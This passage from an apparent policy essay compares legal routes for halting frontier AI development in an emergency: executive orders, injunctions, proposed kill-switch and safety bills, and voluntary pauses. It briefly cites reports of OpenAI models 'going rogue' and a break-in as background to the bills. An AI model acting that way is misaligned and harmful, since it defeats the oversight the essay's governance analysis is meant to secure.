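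OpenAI could make a promise to pause binding by accepting an injunction, as Florida's argument about the mast suggests. The judge would then not have to settle the disputed evidence, and the company could not quietly restart when a rival got ahead. A consent order of this kind could be ready within days. But a company willing to sign one is probably willing to pause anyway. It may still welcome a commitment it can show to its investors.

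The White House already has an arrangement for model releases that falls between an agreement and a licence. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this unpublished framework a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear even which models it covers. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. As with the June request to OpenAI, a judge would find little in these steps to block.

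### How the options compare

The entries for laws that do not exist yet assume that Congress or California passes them roughly as proposed.

| Option | Speed | Likely duration | Evidence needed | Risk of being overturned | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful federal order | Same day | Days to months | None at first, then enough to worry a judge | High | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Same day | Weeks or months | A covered incident | Low if the incident is clear | No, in committee |
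| SAFE AI Act | Same day, if the emergency power works as described | Not settled | Not settled | Probably low | No, a discussion draft |
| California's shutdown power | Same day | Not settled | An emergency, not yet defined | Moderate, on constitutional grounds | No, a recommendation |
| Anthropic's bill | A day or more, once a judge agrees | Until the court lifts the block | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | Low | No, under revision |
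| Lawsuit by a state or private group | Weeks or months | Until an appeal or the end of the trial | A breach of existing law and likely harm | Moderate | Yes, with cases pending |
| Voluntary pause | Same day | As long as the company chooses | Whatever convinces its managers | None | Yes, if the company agrees |

A president facing an emergency this month would realistically have to choose between asking the developer to stop and issuing a legally doubtful order. The president should normally ask first. Asking may fail, and it gives the developer warning, but a request was enough to make OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. An order is also easier to defend if the developer has already refused.

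### Could a doubtful order be a bridge?

A legally doubtful order could halt development until a lawful measure replaces it. How well this works depends on how long the replacement takes to arrange. On the invented odds in the earlier example, the replacement would arrive in time in 70% of cases if it took 18 days to arrange, and in 20% if it took 60.

Of the alternatives to an order, an agreement has the best evidence behind it, since the June directive led to an agreement in 18 days. But limits on a developer's own research would be much harder to agree on than a new filter.

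Congress could act as quickly as it did in 1933 if the text were ready, and the Kill Switch Act is only 15 pages long. But Congress would still have to add a trigger that covers internal research, and experts would argue about that part. A halt that began during a holiday recess might also lose a week before members returned to Washington.

A court order is the least likely replacement. Government lawyers could request their own injunction on the first day of the halt, but they would have to name a law the developer was breaking. If there were an obvious one, the original halt order would not have been so doubtful. Anthropic's bill would solve this problem by giving the government a claim to bring.

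A president who wanted the order to last only until Congress acts should write that into it. The order could name the bill and end automatically if Congress votes it down. That might answer Judge Lamberth's complaint in the wind cases that the government had stopped everything while it made up its mind, because here Congress would make the decision. But naming the bill would also draw the judge's attention to the missing authority. The developer would argue that a president who asks Congress for a power has admitted not having it. That isn't quite right, since presidents sometimes ask for a law just to remove doubt, but the argument would be effective in a hearing.

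None of these replacements would last on its own. Barnett thinks governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth are a step toward such restrictions, while a shutdown order for one system is not.

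### Does being ready weaken the pressure to legislate?

Congress may feel less need to act if it expects the president to improvise, as happened during the long lapse of the export-control law. Members might also prefer not to vote on stopping a popular and profitable industry if a president will stop it and take the blame.

The events of 2026 give this worry only limited support. In June the government showed that it would stretch an old statute to restrict a model, and the bills came afterwards. Lieu and Moran presented the Kill Switch Act as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and Lieu said the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). But Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in probably explains the timing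 of the announcement better than it explains the bill. The dates alone don't show whether the June directive prompted the bill, but the directive did not prevent its drafting.

Improvised orders can add to the pressure for legislation by giving companies a reason to support it. A developer that could receive an unexplained letter on a Friday afternoon has good reason to want published rules for when an order can be issued, and a way to challenge one in court. Anthropic asked for a statutory process after the June directive, and Just Security described the episode as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable regulatory system.

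Whether preparing an order makes Congress complacent depends largely on whether Congress knows about it. A secret draft can't have that effect, but a president who publicly claims to have all the necessary power already could, and would also make the bills look redundant. The better course is to prepare the order and press for the law at the same time, even though a failed bill would weaken the order.

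### "No law will pass in time"

The most common reply is that Congress is too slow. None of the bills has passed either house. If the Kill Switch Act does not pass within weeks, it has to start over in January, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after becoming law. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem. Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. On that timetable, a president who waited for a proper regulator would act too late.

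The objection is strong against a regulator, which needs staff, tests and rules, but much weaker against an emergency power. A power to order a 30-day halt needs a trigger, a time limit and a court to review it, and can take effect the day the president signs the bill. The order clause in the Kill Switch Act does not depend on the rules that Homeland Security would have 90 days to write. Congress could pass a similar clause separately and debate licensing later.

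In an emergency, a president who wanted to halt AI would not veto a bill that allowed it, but the bill would still need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. Frightened legislators can find those votes quickly, though they may write a power that is too broad. That is a reason to agree on the text now, even if there aren't yet enough votes to pass it.

None of this would help a president who had to decide before Congress could meet. In that case the objection is right, and the doubtful order is the only way to stop an unwilling developer the same day.
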